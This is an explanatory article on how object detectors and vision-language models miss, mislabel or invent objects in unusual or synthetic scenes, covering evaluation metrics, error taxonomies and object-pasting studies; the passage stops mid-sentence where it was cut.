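# How object detectors fail on camouflaged and out-of-place objects in synthetic test scenes

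## What is a semantic or contextual failure of an object detector?

An object detector is a computer model that finds the objects in an image. It draws a box around each one and gives it a class, such as "dog" or "train", and a confidence score. A semantic failure occurs when a detector misses, mislabels or invents an object because of what the scene contains. The failure is contextual when the detector is misled by the background, the other objects, or the object's position or scale, rather than by the object itself. Researchers look for such failures using synthetic scenes, which are test images pasted together, rendered in 3D or produced with a generative model.

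In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-5 a photograph of an office with a train in it. GPT-5 recognised the computer mouse but missed the prominent train. When shown a picture of a baseball field, it correctly answered that there was no car but reported a sports ball that was not there. In both cases, the wrong answer was the one that the setting made likely, because a train is unexpected in an office and a ball is expected on a baseball field.

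GPT-5 is not strictly an object detector, because in this test it answered questions in words instead of drawing bounding boxes. It made the same kind of mistake a detector can make, but a detector's mistakes take more work to count.

### What a detector outputs, and when a box counts as correct

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each detected object as five numbers: two for a corner of its bounding box, two for the box's height and width, and one for the class. Detectors usually add a confidence score for the class, and some add an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. Many detectors first produce several overlapping boxes around the same object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and discards others of the same class that overlap it too much. Newer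 DETR-type detectors, which use transformer networks, don't use this step.

The detector's user sets a confidence threshold and discards every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.25, a train that scores 0.20 does not appear in the results. The detector may therefore have located a missed object but scored it too low.

Researchers check whether a detector's box is in the right place by comparing it with a box that a person drew (the "ground truth"). The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 50 pixels, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or about 0.33.

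*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out the common rule that a predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a ground-truth box exceeds a chosen threshold and its class is correct, and a false positive otherwise. The challenge for Open Images, a large public image collection, sets the threshold at 0.5. The shifted box fails at that threshold, and if the detector offers no better box, the failure counts as both a false detection and a missed object. A box shifted by 33 pixels would have passed. Some objects counted as missed in published scores were found but boxed badly, and context may have had nothing to do with it.

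Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so one pair of figures describes the detector at only one threshold. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) describes calculating it by ranking all detections of a class from most to least confident, going down the list, and averaging the precision at evenly spaced levels of recall.

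Suppose a test set holds four trains and a detector returns five "train" boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first train, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, so precision there counts as zero. AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Researchers then average AP over classes, and often over IoU thresholds. *RipBench* (2026), a test of rip-current detection, reports AP at an IoU of 0.5 and the mean over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.62 is correct at the lowest three of those thresholds and wrong at the other seven.

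AP summarizes a detector's overall performance well but is poor at revealing contextual failures. If 5 of the 1,000 trains in a test set stand in odd places, a detector can miss all five and lose only half a percentage point of recall. A related problem, described by Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Stranger Things*, is that training and test sets draw on the same patterns, so a model can rely on what usually appears with an object without scoring lower on a standard benchmark. This is the main reason for building unusual scenes deliberately.

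### Which models the term covers

Research on contextual failure mixes several kinds of model, and their errors are not directly comparable.

An image classifier labels the whole image without locating any object. If it labels a picture of a boat on water "boat", the label is correct even if all the evidence came from the water. A detector also has to put a box on the boat, which is harder to do using the water alone, though the surroundings can still raise or lower the box's score.

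Traditional detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and the early YOLO models, have a fixed list of classes. One trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, can report only 80 categories. An open-vocabulary detector lets the user name the classes in text when running it. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro accepts a string such as "sports ball.person.car.traffic light", and OWLv2 accepts a phrase such as "an image of truck". Both return bounding boxes with scores.

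A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. Li and colleagues asked questions of the form "Is there a train in the image?" in four wordings, because the wording can change the answer. A yes-or-no answer has no box or ranking, so AP does not apply, and researchers calculate precision and recall from the answers instead. A "yes" also does not show whether the model identified the right part of the image. To compare the answers directly with detectors' results, Li and colleagues had to ignore the detectors' boxes and count any detection with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a "yes".

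### Changing pixels and changing the scene

Much of the research on fooling detectors concerns something else, namely tiny changes to pixel values. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the standard definition. Take an image x with correct answer y, and a model with parameters θ. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the model's error, L, as large as possible:

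maximise L(x + δ, θ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. If ε were 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a person comparing the two images would probably notice no difference. Only the pixel values change, while the objects, their positions and the correct answer stay the same.

A semantic change alters thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the limit ε has no useful meaning here. *Putting visual object recognition in context*, by Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, uses the example of a cow in the ocean. A person sees the change at once and still identifies the cow. Adding an object can also change the correct answer, in which case the tester has to update the ground truth. This is a practical weakness of synthetic scenes, because a person or another model has to check what each generated scene contains, whereas the old labels remain valid after a small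 pixel perturbation.

The two approaches overlap a little. A printed patch or painted pattern is visible, but an optimiser designs it pixel by pixel. Some pixel attacks also use context. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that selects "helper" objects, which usually appear beside the target, and alters their labels as well as the target's, because this makes the attack more likely to work. Both kinds of attack can make the detector miss an object, mislabel it or report one that isn't there.

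A scene is adversarial if somebody chose or optimised it because it makes a model fail. For example, a researcher may generate thousands of pictures and keep those in which the detector fails, or have a program adjust the position of a sofa until the detector misses it. This narrow meaning doesn't require an attacker, although the word suggests one. A sofa that has accidentally fallen off a lorry onto a motorway poses the same problem for a car's camera.

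How a scene was chosen limits what one can conclude from it. If a researcher renders 10,000 scenes and keeps the 100 that the detector gets wrong, the detector fails on 100% of the final set but only 1% of the rendered scenes. Neither figure is the failure rate on real roads or in real offices. Gairola and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing combinations of objects by how rarely they occur together in COCO, whether or not a particular model fails on them. Such scenes are unusual but not adversarial in the strict sense.

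### Why a model uses context at all

Context can mislead detectors, but it is useful because an object's own pixels are often not enough to identify it. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition*, note that the influence of context shows when an object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. They illustrate this with a blurred street scene in which people see a car and a pedestrian, although the pedestrian is the same blob as the car, turned by 90 degrees.

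A detector that looks only at small patches also raises more false alarms as the number of classes grows. *Using the Forest to See the Trees* (Torralba, Murphy and Freeman, 2010) gives the example of a detector that raises one false alarm per class in every ten images. With 1,000 classes, that makes 100 false alarms in each image. Most of them will be in implausible places, such as a car in the sky, and knowledge of the scene can remove them. The paper's system computed a rough summary of the whole image, used it to estimate the type of scene and how many cars to expect at what height, and combined the estimate with the detector's scores by Bayes' rule. This lowered the scores of confident detections in unlikely places and raised those of weak detections in likely places.

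In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, which come from the setting, by the strength of the local evidence to give the odds after looking at the object. This illustrative example assumes that the setting and the local evidence are separate sources of information. The pixels inside the box favour "train" by 5 to 1. The prior odds of a train are 1 to 1 at a railway station and perhaps 1 to 100 in an office.

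Station: 5/1 × 1/1 = 5 to 1, a probability of 5/6, or 83%

Office: 5/1 × 1/100 = 5 to 100, a probability of 5/105, or about 5%

The pixels are the same in both cases, but at any ordinary threshold the detector misses the train in the office. Context can also make the model detect an object that isn't there. If the local evidence from an empty patch of grass on a baseball field is 5 to 1 against a ball, and the setting favours one by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 20/5, or 4 to 1 in favour. The model then reports a ball with 80% confidence.

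Torralba and colleagues warned that their system could wrongly eliminate an out-of-context object if the local evidence was ambiguous, and that it would not rule out a false detection in a plausible place. In one of their test images, where the layout resembled a street, the system confused boats with cars.

The 5% is correct on those numbers. If trains really are that rare in offices and the evidence really is that weak, a model that answered "train" every time would be wrong 20 times out of 21. But the train in the ORIC photograph was prominent, and a clear view of a train ought to favour "train" by far more than 5 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, the probability of a train would be 99%, even in an office. So GPT-5 either drew too little from the part of the image with the train in it or gave the office too much weight, and we can't tell which from a single wrong answer. Li and colleagues describe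 the problem as weak local evidence against a strong expectation from the scene. Gairola and colleagues emphasize over-reliance, where a model predicts an object from its typical neighbours rather than from its own visual features. These different faults may need different remedies.

Current detectors do not carry out this sum as a separate step. The 2010 system did, so researchers could read its expectations directly. What a neural network has learned about offices and trains is spread through its weights, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour. The odds are a way of thinking about the result and do not describe how the network computes it.

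Adding context brings these risks but usually improves a detector only slightly, according to Barnea and Ben-Shahar, who collected results from 12 papers that added context to an existing detector. On PASCAL, an older standard test set, most methods gained less than 2 points of AP (on a scale of 100) for most classes, and some classes got worse. This is partly because context helps distinguish a train from background but not a well-placed box from a badly placed one on the same train, so it raises the detector's confidence in both boxes. Most methods gained substantially on a few classes, including trains, which suggests that the setting is unusually informative about trains, the object GPT-5 missed.

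Camouflage weakens the local evidence. If an object resembles its background, that evidence may be only 1 to 1, which is no evidence. The probability of a train at the station then drops from 83% to 50%, even though a station is where one would expect a train. In the office, it drops to about 1%.

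## How are these failures sorted and counted?

A detector can miss a train in an office and a camouflaged train at a station for different reasons. Researchers therefore sort failures separately by outcome (what the detector got wrong) and by cause (what was unusual in the scene). Once someone has labelled the image, fixed rules determine the outcome. The cause is harder to determine because something unusual in the scene may have had nothing to do with the error.

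### Sorting by outcome

Take an invented photograph of a beach with four labelled objects: a person, a dog, a surfboard and a sofa. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a detector returns five boxes:

| Reported class | Confidence | Best overlap (IoU) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0.85 with the person | Correct |
| Surfboard | 0.80 | 0.40 with the surfboard | Badly placed |
| Boat | 0.60 | 0.75 with the sofa | Mislabelled |
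| Person | 0.45 | 0.60 with the same person | Duplicate |
| Umbrella | 0.30 | 0.02 with any object | False detection |

No box touches the dog, so the dog is a missed object.

These outcomes follow the rules in *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors' errors. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 is well placed. It is correct if its class is right, mislabelled if its class is wrong, and a duplicate if a higher-scoring box has already matched the same object. A box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is badly placed, with a separate error type if its class is also wrong. A box with an IoU below 0.1 is a false detection in the narrow sense that nobody labelled an object there.

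AP uses a cruder count. It counts all four faulty boxes as false positives, and the dog, the sofa and the surfboard as false negatives. TIDE pairs the sofa with the "boat" box and the surfboard with its misplaced box, so only the dog counts as missed. One paper could therefore report one missed object and another could report three for the same photograph.

The 0.1 and 0.5 thresholds go back to *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), in which Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai sorted the false positives of two detectors on the PASCAL test set. They counted duplicate detections as badly placed boxes, since better placement would have avoided both kinds of error. They also separated confusion between similar classes, such as dogs and cats, from confusion between dissimilar ones, such as bottles and people. They analysed missed objects separately, by size, viewpoint and how much of the object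 was hidden. When they accepted any box with an overlap of at least 0.1, the number of missed objects fell by 40% to 85%, depending on the class and the detector.

In *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, Borji (2020) checked one class at a time. Under his rules, the "boat" box is compared only with real boats. This beach has none, so the box counts as a class confusion, like the umbrella, and the sofa counts as a second missed object.

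All three schemes depend on complete labels. Bolya and colleagues found that bad labels explained 50 of the 100 most confident false detections that Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, made on COCO, and 30 of the 100 most confident placement errors.

### How the thresholds move the counts

Suppose the detector also drew a good box around the dog, with a confidence of only 0.15. The table below sorts the same output at five confidence thresholds, again by TIDE's rules.

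| Threshold | Correct | Badly placed | Mislabelled | Duplicate | False detection | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 25% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 changes the sofa from a mislabelled object to a missed one, although the model's output is the same. At 0.90 every error is a miss. If unusual settings appear to cause mostly misses, that may therefore be due more to the threshold than to the settings.

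The IoU threshold matters as much. Bolya and colleagues estimated how many points of AP Mask R-CNN would gain on COCO if each type of error were fixed. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, fixing badly placed boxes would add 6.2 points and fixing missed objects 7.0. At 0.9, bad placement was by far the largest source of error, and fixing it would add 55.1 points, compared with 4.9 for missed objects.

### Why the order of fixes matters

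Those estimates come from correcting one type of error in the detector's output and recalculating AP. Some earlier tools, including the one supplied with COCO, corrected the types one after another and kept each correction in place. The advantage is that the gains add up to 100, but the results depend on the order of correction.

The gain from removing each type of error depends on the order of removal, as precision alone shows. Suppose a detector returns 10 correct boxes, 10 duplicates and 10 false detections, for a precision of 10/30, or 33%. Removing the duplicates raises precision to 10/20, or 50%, a gain of 17 points. Removing the false detections then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. If the order is reversed, removing the false detections gains 17 points and removing the duplicates gains 50. The type removed last looks three times as important because fewer other errors remain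 in the denominator.

When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of two corrections in the COCO tool, false detections appeared to matter much less. Their own method applies each correction separately to the uncorrected output. In the example above, correcting either type of error alone would then add 17 points. These gains total only 34 of the 67 points the detector is short of, so they can be used to rank the error types but not to divide the whole loss between them.

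Borji corrected errors in sequence. For FCOS, another detector, he gives an AP on COCO of 42.8 at the start, 69.6 after removing class confusions, 80.8 after correcting placement, 85.4 after removing duplicates and 100 after adding missed objects. He concluded that class confusion contributes most. But the 42.8 is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while the corrections use a threshold of 0.5, at which FCOS scores 62.6 before any correction. Starting from 62.6, removing class confusions adds 7.0 points, correcting placement 11.2, removing duplicates 4.6 and adding missed objects 14.6. Missed objects then give the largest gain, though they were also corrected last, and that position inflates an error's apparent contribution the most.

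### Sorting by what is unusual in the scene

An outcome does not show which part of the detector went wrong. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that most of the errors that TIDE counts as badly placed came from the part of the detector that assigns classes. For example, a detector can produce a good box and then discard it in favour of a worse one with a higher class score. The outcome also does not identify anything in the scene, so researchers need a second list for that. The table below crosses six kinds of unusual scene with the five outcomes.

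| What is unusual | Missed | Mislabelled | Badly placed | Duplicate | False detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companions | Cup among engine parts | | One box around a bicycle and the sheep beside it | | Fork reported beside a plate of screws |
| Background | Train in an office | Dog against the sky called a bird | | | |
| Position or scale | Car a few pixels wide | | | Lorry filling the frame, boxed as cab and as trailer | |
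| Pose | Bicycle lying on the ground | Overturned chair called a table | | | |
| Similarity to background | White car in snow | | Box around only the head of a cat on a matching rug | | Knot of bark reported as a bird |
| Class never trained on | | | | | Meerkat reported as a cat |

The train example is a GPT-5 error from ORIC, and the dog example is a real detector's error, described below. The other examples are illustrations, and an empty cell means only that the table gives no example. The rows overlap because one scene can be unusual in several ways. A train in an office has both an unusual background and unusual objects around it, so a tester has to change them separately to find out which one mattered. The ball that GPT-5 reported on a baseball field doesn't clearly fit any row, because the scene was unusual only in having no ball.

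The first five rows are cases of covariate shift and the last is new-class shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish the two shifts by whether the correct label is one the model learned. If a model learned to tell apes from bears, a picture of an unfamiliar kind of ape is covariate shift because "ape" is still correct, while a picture of a meerkat is new-class shift because neither label is.

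What counts as a failure depends on whether the object's class is new to the detector. A detector with a fixed list of classes that includes sofas should find a sofa on a beach, and recall measures whether it does. If meerkats are not on the list, the detector should draw no box around one, so recall for meerkats is meaningless and the only possible error is a false detection. (If the testers had labelled the meerkat, the same box would count as mislabelled.) With an open-vocabulary detector, the user can type "meerkat", and whether the class is new depends on training data that the user may be unable to inspect.

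Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for changes in the labels, so they would class a train in an office as a covariate shift, even though this field calls the resulting failure semantic. The definition assumes that x is the whole image. A person who sees the whole office picture still says "train". If x were only an ambiguous patch of pixels, the most likely label would change with the setting, as it did in the odds calculation for the station and the office.

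Models also fail on ordinary images like those they were trained on, which Jaeger and colleagues list as a third source of error, unrelated to shift. A detector that misses a sofa on a beach might have missed the same sofa in a living room. Counting that miss in the "background" row describes the scene accurately but may misidentify the cause.

### Finding groups of failures automatically

Nobody can sort thousands of failures into such a table by hand. One automatic approach looks for error slices, which are subgroups of a test set with an unusually high error rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives the usual definition:

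average error in the group > average error overall + ε

The researcher chooses the margin ε. The group must also be coherent, meaning that a person can see what its members have in common. If a detector misses 10% of all bicycles but 35% of those lying on the ground, the bicycles on the ground qualify at a margin of 20 percentage points.

Early methods clustered the failures by their numerical representations and had a person or a captioning model describe each cluster. According to *HiBug2* (2025), several studies found that these clusters were often incoherent. Newer methods, including HiBug2, describe the images first and then search for combinations of descriptions with many errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms groups from concepts and measures how much of each group consists of a single known failure. Most of this work concerns classifiers. *VISLIX* (2025) points out that a detector's errors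 depend on the object and its immediate surroundings, and that verbal descriptions tend to be too general to capture finer differences.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed specifically for detectors. A language model first proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. This last step is meant to catch matches that the vision-language model hallucinated, since these should have no consistent relation to the errors.

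To test the method, three researchers defined 21 groups of detection failures (and another 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects) from the errors of several models on more than 12,000 real images. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching failures to the groups. The method's precision among its ten highest-ranked matches was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. That is a useful gain, but the researchers made the test easier by replacing every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, so the method never had to deal with stray errors. The check on rising errors is also fairly lenient. It takes the steepest slope in any window of objects, and a window may hold as few as five, so some conditions will pass by luck.

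A real error pattern may have a different cause from the one its description suggests. For example, a detector might miss 40% of small bicycles and 10% of large ones, whatever their pose. If 80% of the bicycles lying on the ground are small, compared with 20% of the upright ones, the detector misses 34% of those on the ground and 16% of those upright. Bicycles lying on the ground do have a higher error rate, but the cause is their size, so standing them upright would not reduce the misses.

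*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes training a questioner model to generate questions that a particular vision-language model answers incorrectly, then sorting those questions by the skill they require. This adaptive search can find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss.

### When a description is only plausible

Another approach is to ask a language model what went wrong in each image. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, kept a photographed vehicle and generated new surroundings that made a detector fail. They then overlaid a Grad-CAM heat map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the detector. They gave GPT-4o the combined image and asked what might have caused the detector to mislabel an object, miss one or report one that was not there. They did not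 tell GPT-4o whether the detector had failed, so that it would not tailor its explanation to the outcome.

In a manual check of the captions for 123 car images, the captions described the picture and the heat map accurately in 99% of cases. They were far less accurate about the detector's failures, with 75% recall but only 24% precision, so most of the failures they mentioned had not happened. For images where the detector had made no mistake, only 17% of captions correctly mentioned no error. The detector mislabelled nothing in the real, unaltered car images, but all but one of their captions suggested that it probably had.

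This is partly due to the prompt, in which GPT-4o is asked what misled the detector and only then told that the answer may be nothing. But the result still counts against the method. In a typical caption, GPT-4o blames attention spread over the road and scenery. If it gives that explanation for successes as well as failures, it hasn't identified what separates them. Zarei and colleagues' own count has the same gap. They report that the detector's attention had strayed to the road in 67% of the images with a missed car, but they give no matching figure for images in which it found the car.

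Heat maps are also uncertain. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) compared several heat-map methods on the dog that a detector called a bird. The paper's own method, which adds patches of the image one at a time to see which combination best restores the detector's output, highlighted the sky. Two others highlighted only the dog's body, and a fourth gave a noisy map. A captioning model would have given a different explanation for each map.

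They got firmer evidence from a detector with a weakness they had created. In 70% of its training images, they put a small square just outside the corner of the object's box, and the detector came to rely on both the square and the object. Their method highlighted both. Two established methods highlighted only the square, and another marked nearly the whole box. Adding a known cause is a good way to check an explanation method, although a neat square is easier to find than a vague association with sky.

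Some schemes include a cause in the label. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) sorts the errors of two small vision-language models into "object blindness" (missing a prominent object), "semantic drift" (naming the right object but describing it wrongly) and "prior bias" (giving an answer that fits the usual scene, whatever the image shows). Of these, only prior bias is a cause; the others are outcomes. GPT-4o assigned the labels from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without seeing the image, so it could identify a typical-sounding answer but not determine whether the model had ignored the image or misread something in it.

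A better test changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. Zarei and colleagues did this with two failed images, changing the season to winter in one and the car's colour to red and then blue in the other. The detector still failed, which suggests that neither the original season nor colour was necessary for those failures.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates the whole process with an agent built on a language model. The agent proposes a feature that a vision model might rely on and tests it by generating and editing images. It then generates new images with and without the feature and compares the model's scores on them. If the scores are too similar, the agent revises its explanation and starts again, usually stopping after two to four rounds. In one case it first concluded that a model favoured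 teddy bears in educational settings. The new images contradicted this, so it changed the explanation to teddy bears that a child was interacting with. A captioning model working only from the first set of images would not have had this evidence.

The researchers evaluated the agent on 130 models in which they had planted a known reliance, and its accuracy improved with repeated testing. The agent also reported that YOLOv8, a common detector, relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. Comparing generated pictures with and without crossings gives much stronger evidence than a caption, but the pictures can differ in lighting, traffic and the size of the people. A stricter test would use a counterfactual image, a copy of one picture with only the crossing removed. Because editing leaves traces, the test would also need a control copy with an equally large patch of plain road repainted.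 If the pedestrian's score fell only in the first copy, the missing crossing would be the likely reason.

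## What happens when an object is pasted where it does not belong?

A direct way to test whether a detector depends on an object's surroundings is to cut the object out of one photograph and paste it into another. The object's pixels stay the same while everything around them changes. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) called this "object transplanting" in *The Elephant in the Room* and used it to put an elephant in a living room.

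### An elephant in a living room

Both the living room and the elephant came from COCO, which supplies an outline for each object. The main detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, was the strongest of the five tested, with an AP of 43 on COCO. The others scored between 21 and 37. All five were trained on COCO, where "elephant" is one of the 80 classes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted elephant around an image of a room and ran the detector at each position. In many positions, the detector missed the elephant. A slight move could also change the elephant's label, in one case to "chair". The elephant even affected the detection of objects it did not touch. The detector stopped detecting a cup and some books, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

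The researchers repeated the test with randomly chosen photographs and objects, moving each object in steps of 10 pixels. In one photograph, the detector found a pasted keyboard with high confidence but relabelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. The paper shows the images in which the most new classes appeared, so its examples illustrate the range of errors but not how common they are.

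To measure frequency, they took 29 images, moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels, and compared the detector's boxes before and after:

match score = total overlap (IoU) of matching boxes / the larger of (original boxes) and (new boxes − 1)

The "− 1" allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose a photograph has four detected objects, and after the paste three are unchanged and one has vanished. The score is 3/4, or 0.75. A placement counts as affected if its score falls below a chosen threshold, so this one counts at 0.95 but not at 0.5. (The paper's table describes the threshold differently, as the overlap that each pair of boxes needs, which would make 0.5 a stricter test.)

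| Placements included | Affected at 0.5 | Affected at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9.0% |

A pasted object can therefore affect the detection of distant objects, but this is much less common than the living-room pictures suggest. The score also excludes the pasted object itself. The paper does not report how often detectors missed or mislabelled the elephant, although readers might expect that result from its title.

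### Six possible causes

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed six causes, and their experiment separates only some of them.

The table gives the best evidence on partial occlusion. Most of the disturbance disappears when the pasted object covers nothing, so covering other objects probably explains much of it. But placements that cover nothing also tend to be further from the other objects, so distance may explain part of the drop in disturbance.

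Contextual reasoning may also cause errors, because a detector may have learned that elephants and bookshelves do not go together. To test this, the researchers copied an object to a new place within its own photograph, which added no unfamiliar class. Errors still occurred, so an unfamiliar combination of objects is not necessary for the detector to fail. But some of these errors also look contextual. The detector called a cow's foot near a television a "remote", and the bottom of a plant near a person's hand a handbag or a cup. The paper gives no error rate for these copies, so we can't tell how much more often the detector fails when the object is unfamiliar.

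A pasted cut-out also has abrupt edges that real photographs don't have, and a detector may react to those. Every altered image in the study has them, including the copies. Separating the effect of the edges from the effect of the strange setting would require pasting the same elephant into a savannah, and the study did not include that test.

The labels may change because networks pool neighbouring values, which can make their output sensitive to small shifts. But sliding the elephant also changes what is behind it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the new background. Shifting the whole finished picture by a few pixels would have been a cleaner test of sensitivity to shifts.

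Non-maximum suppression could explain some of the changes far from the elephant. If the elephant partly covers object A, the detector may no longer report A. Box B, which A's box had suppressed, then survives and may suppress a third box. This chain could continue until it reaches objects far from the elephant. Comparing the boxes before and after suppression would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

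Rosenfeld and colleagues thought the root cause was probably "feature interference". A detector classifies an object from a rectangular region that includes some background, and the features in that region also depend on pixels outside it. They illustrated this with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label. Blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box as well changed it to "cat", and filling the area outside with random noise changed it to "dog". The cat's pixels never changed, so its surroundings must have determined the label. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, but it comes from one cat, and random noise rarely appears in the images a detector processes.

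*The Elephant in the Room* treats occlusion and context as special cases of interference. That may be right, but it makes interference so broad an explanation that few results could contradict it. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, John Tsotsos, who co-wrote the paper, described the top of a neural network as having "everything connected to everything". He contrasted this with people, who can notice that they are confused and look again.

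### Testing a detector without labels

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and check whether it does. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, applied the idea to detectors with a tool called MetaOD. It adds an object to a photograph without covering any of the objects already there, then checks that:

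detections in the new image, minus the added object = detections in the original

MetaOD needs no human labels because it treats the detector's output on the original image as the correct answer. It calculates AP for the new image against that output and reports an error if AP is below 100%. It can therefore test a commercial service without any knowledge of how the service works. However, the test measures consistency, not accuracy. A detector can pass despite missing the same dog in both images, or fail because it correctly drops a false detection after the paste.

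MetaOD chooses objects that suit the scene. If the photograph contains birds, the tool may add another bird of similar appearance, resized to match. It places the new object close to an existing one, because a pilot study found 2,529 errors with that approach and 1,454 with random placement. When a placement causes an error, the tool moves the object towards the centre of the group to look for more errors.

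| Detector | Images tested | Images with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 38,939 | 6,060 | 15.6% |
| Google | 18,655 | 2,738 | 14.7% |
| Microsoft | 20,453 | 2,494 | 12.2% |
| IBM | 13,280 | 1,515 | 11.4% |
| Four publicly available models | 200,879 | 25,538 | 12.7% |

These shares can't be used to rank the services, because Amazon's detector found almost three times as many objects in the original photographs as IBM's and so had more detections that could be lost. They also aren't failure rates for ordinary photographs, because MetaOD searches for placements that cause errors, and 9,386 of the 38,345 errors came from moving an object that had already caused one. Wang and Su checked about 800 of the images by hand and found only missed objects and false detections, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes.

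Adding another bird to a group of birds often changed what the detector reported nearby, even though the bird was not out of place. Some of the changes in the living room detections may therefore have had nothing to do with elephants being unusual there.

### Separating the paste from the place

To separate the two effects, researchers need to paste the same objects into both suitable and unsuitable scenes. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman made a set of such images, and Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used it in *When Pigs Fly* to compare people with several models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for medium-sized objects, about two thumbs wide at arm's length.

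| | Original photograph | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Minimal surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.1 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 |
| DenseNet | 67.1 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 |

Faster R-CNN lost 12 points when the object was pasted into a scene where it belonged, and another 14 when it was pasted into one where it did not. Nearly half of the loss came from the pasting itself, which caused unnatural edges, wrong relative sizes and similar faults. People lost 13 points and then another 27, so the unsuitable scene affected them more than it affected the detector.

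DenseNet, a classifier, received only the cropped object and a few surrounding pixels. The crop showed too little of the scene to reveal that the object was out of place, but accuracy still fell by 12 points between the original and the unfitting scene. The strip of background around the object was apparently enough to cause errors, which fits the feature-interference explanation.

These figures measure only recognition, because Bomatter and colleagues showed people where the object was and gave Faster R-CNN the correct bounding box. In normal use, a detector also has to find the object.

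They avoided cut-out edges altogether in a second set of 15,773 images, which they rendered in a 3D model of seven apartments. It covers 36 classes of household object in six conditions:

- in a normal place
- with the surroundings replaced by grey or noise
- floating 25 centimetres above its support
- in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom
- both floating and in an unlikely place
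- enlarged to two, three or four times its normal size

About 400 people saw where each object would appear, viewed the image for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. Normal surroundings helped them, especially with small objects. Each kind of violation reduced their accuracy. They did much worse on small objects that were both floating and in an unlikely place than on small objects with no surroundings. Enlarging an object also reduced accuracy, although a larger object should be easier to recognise.

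Bomatter and colleagues then built a model, CRTNet, that can rely less on context when the object is clear. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, then combines them:

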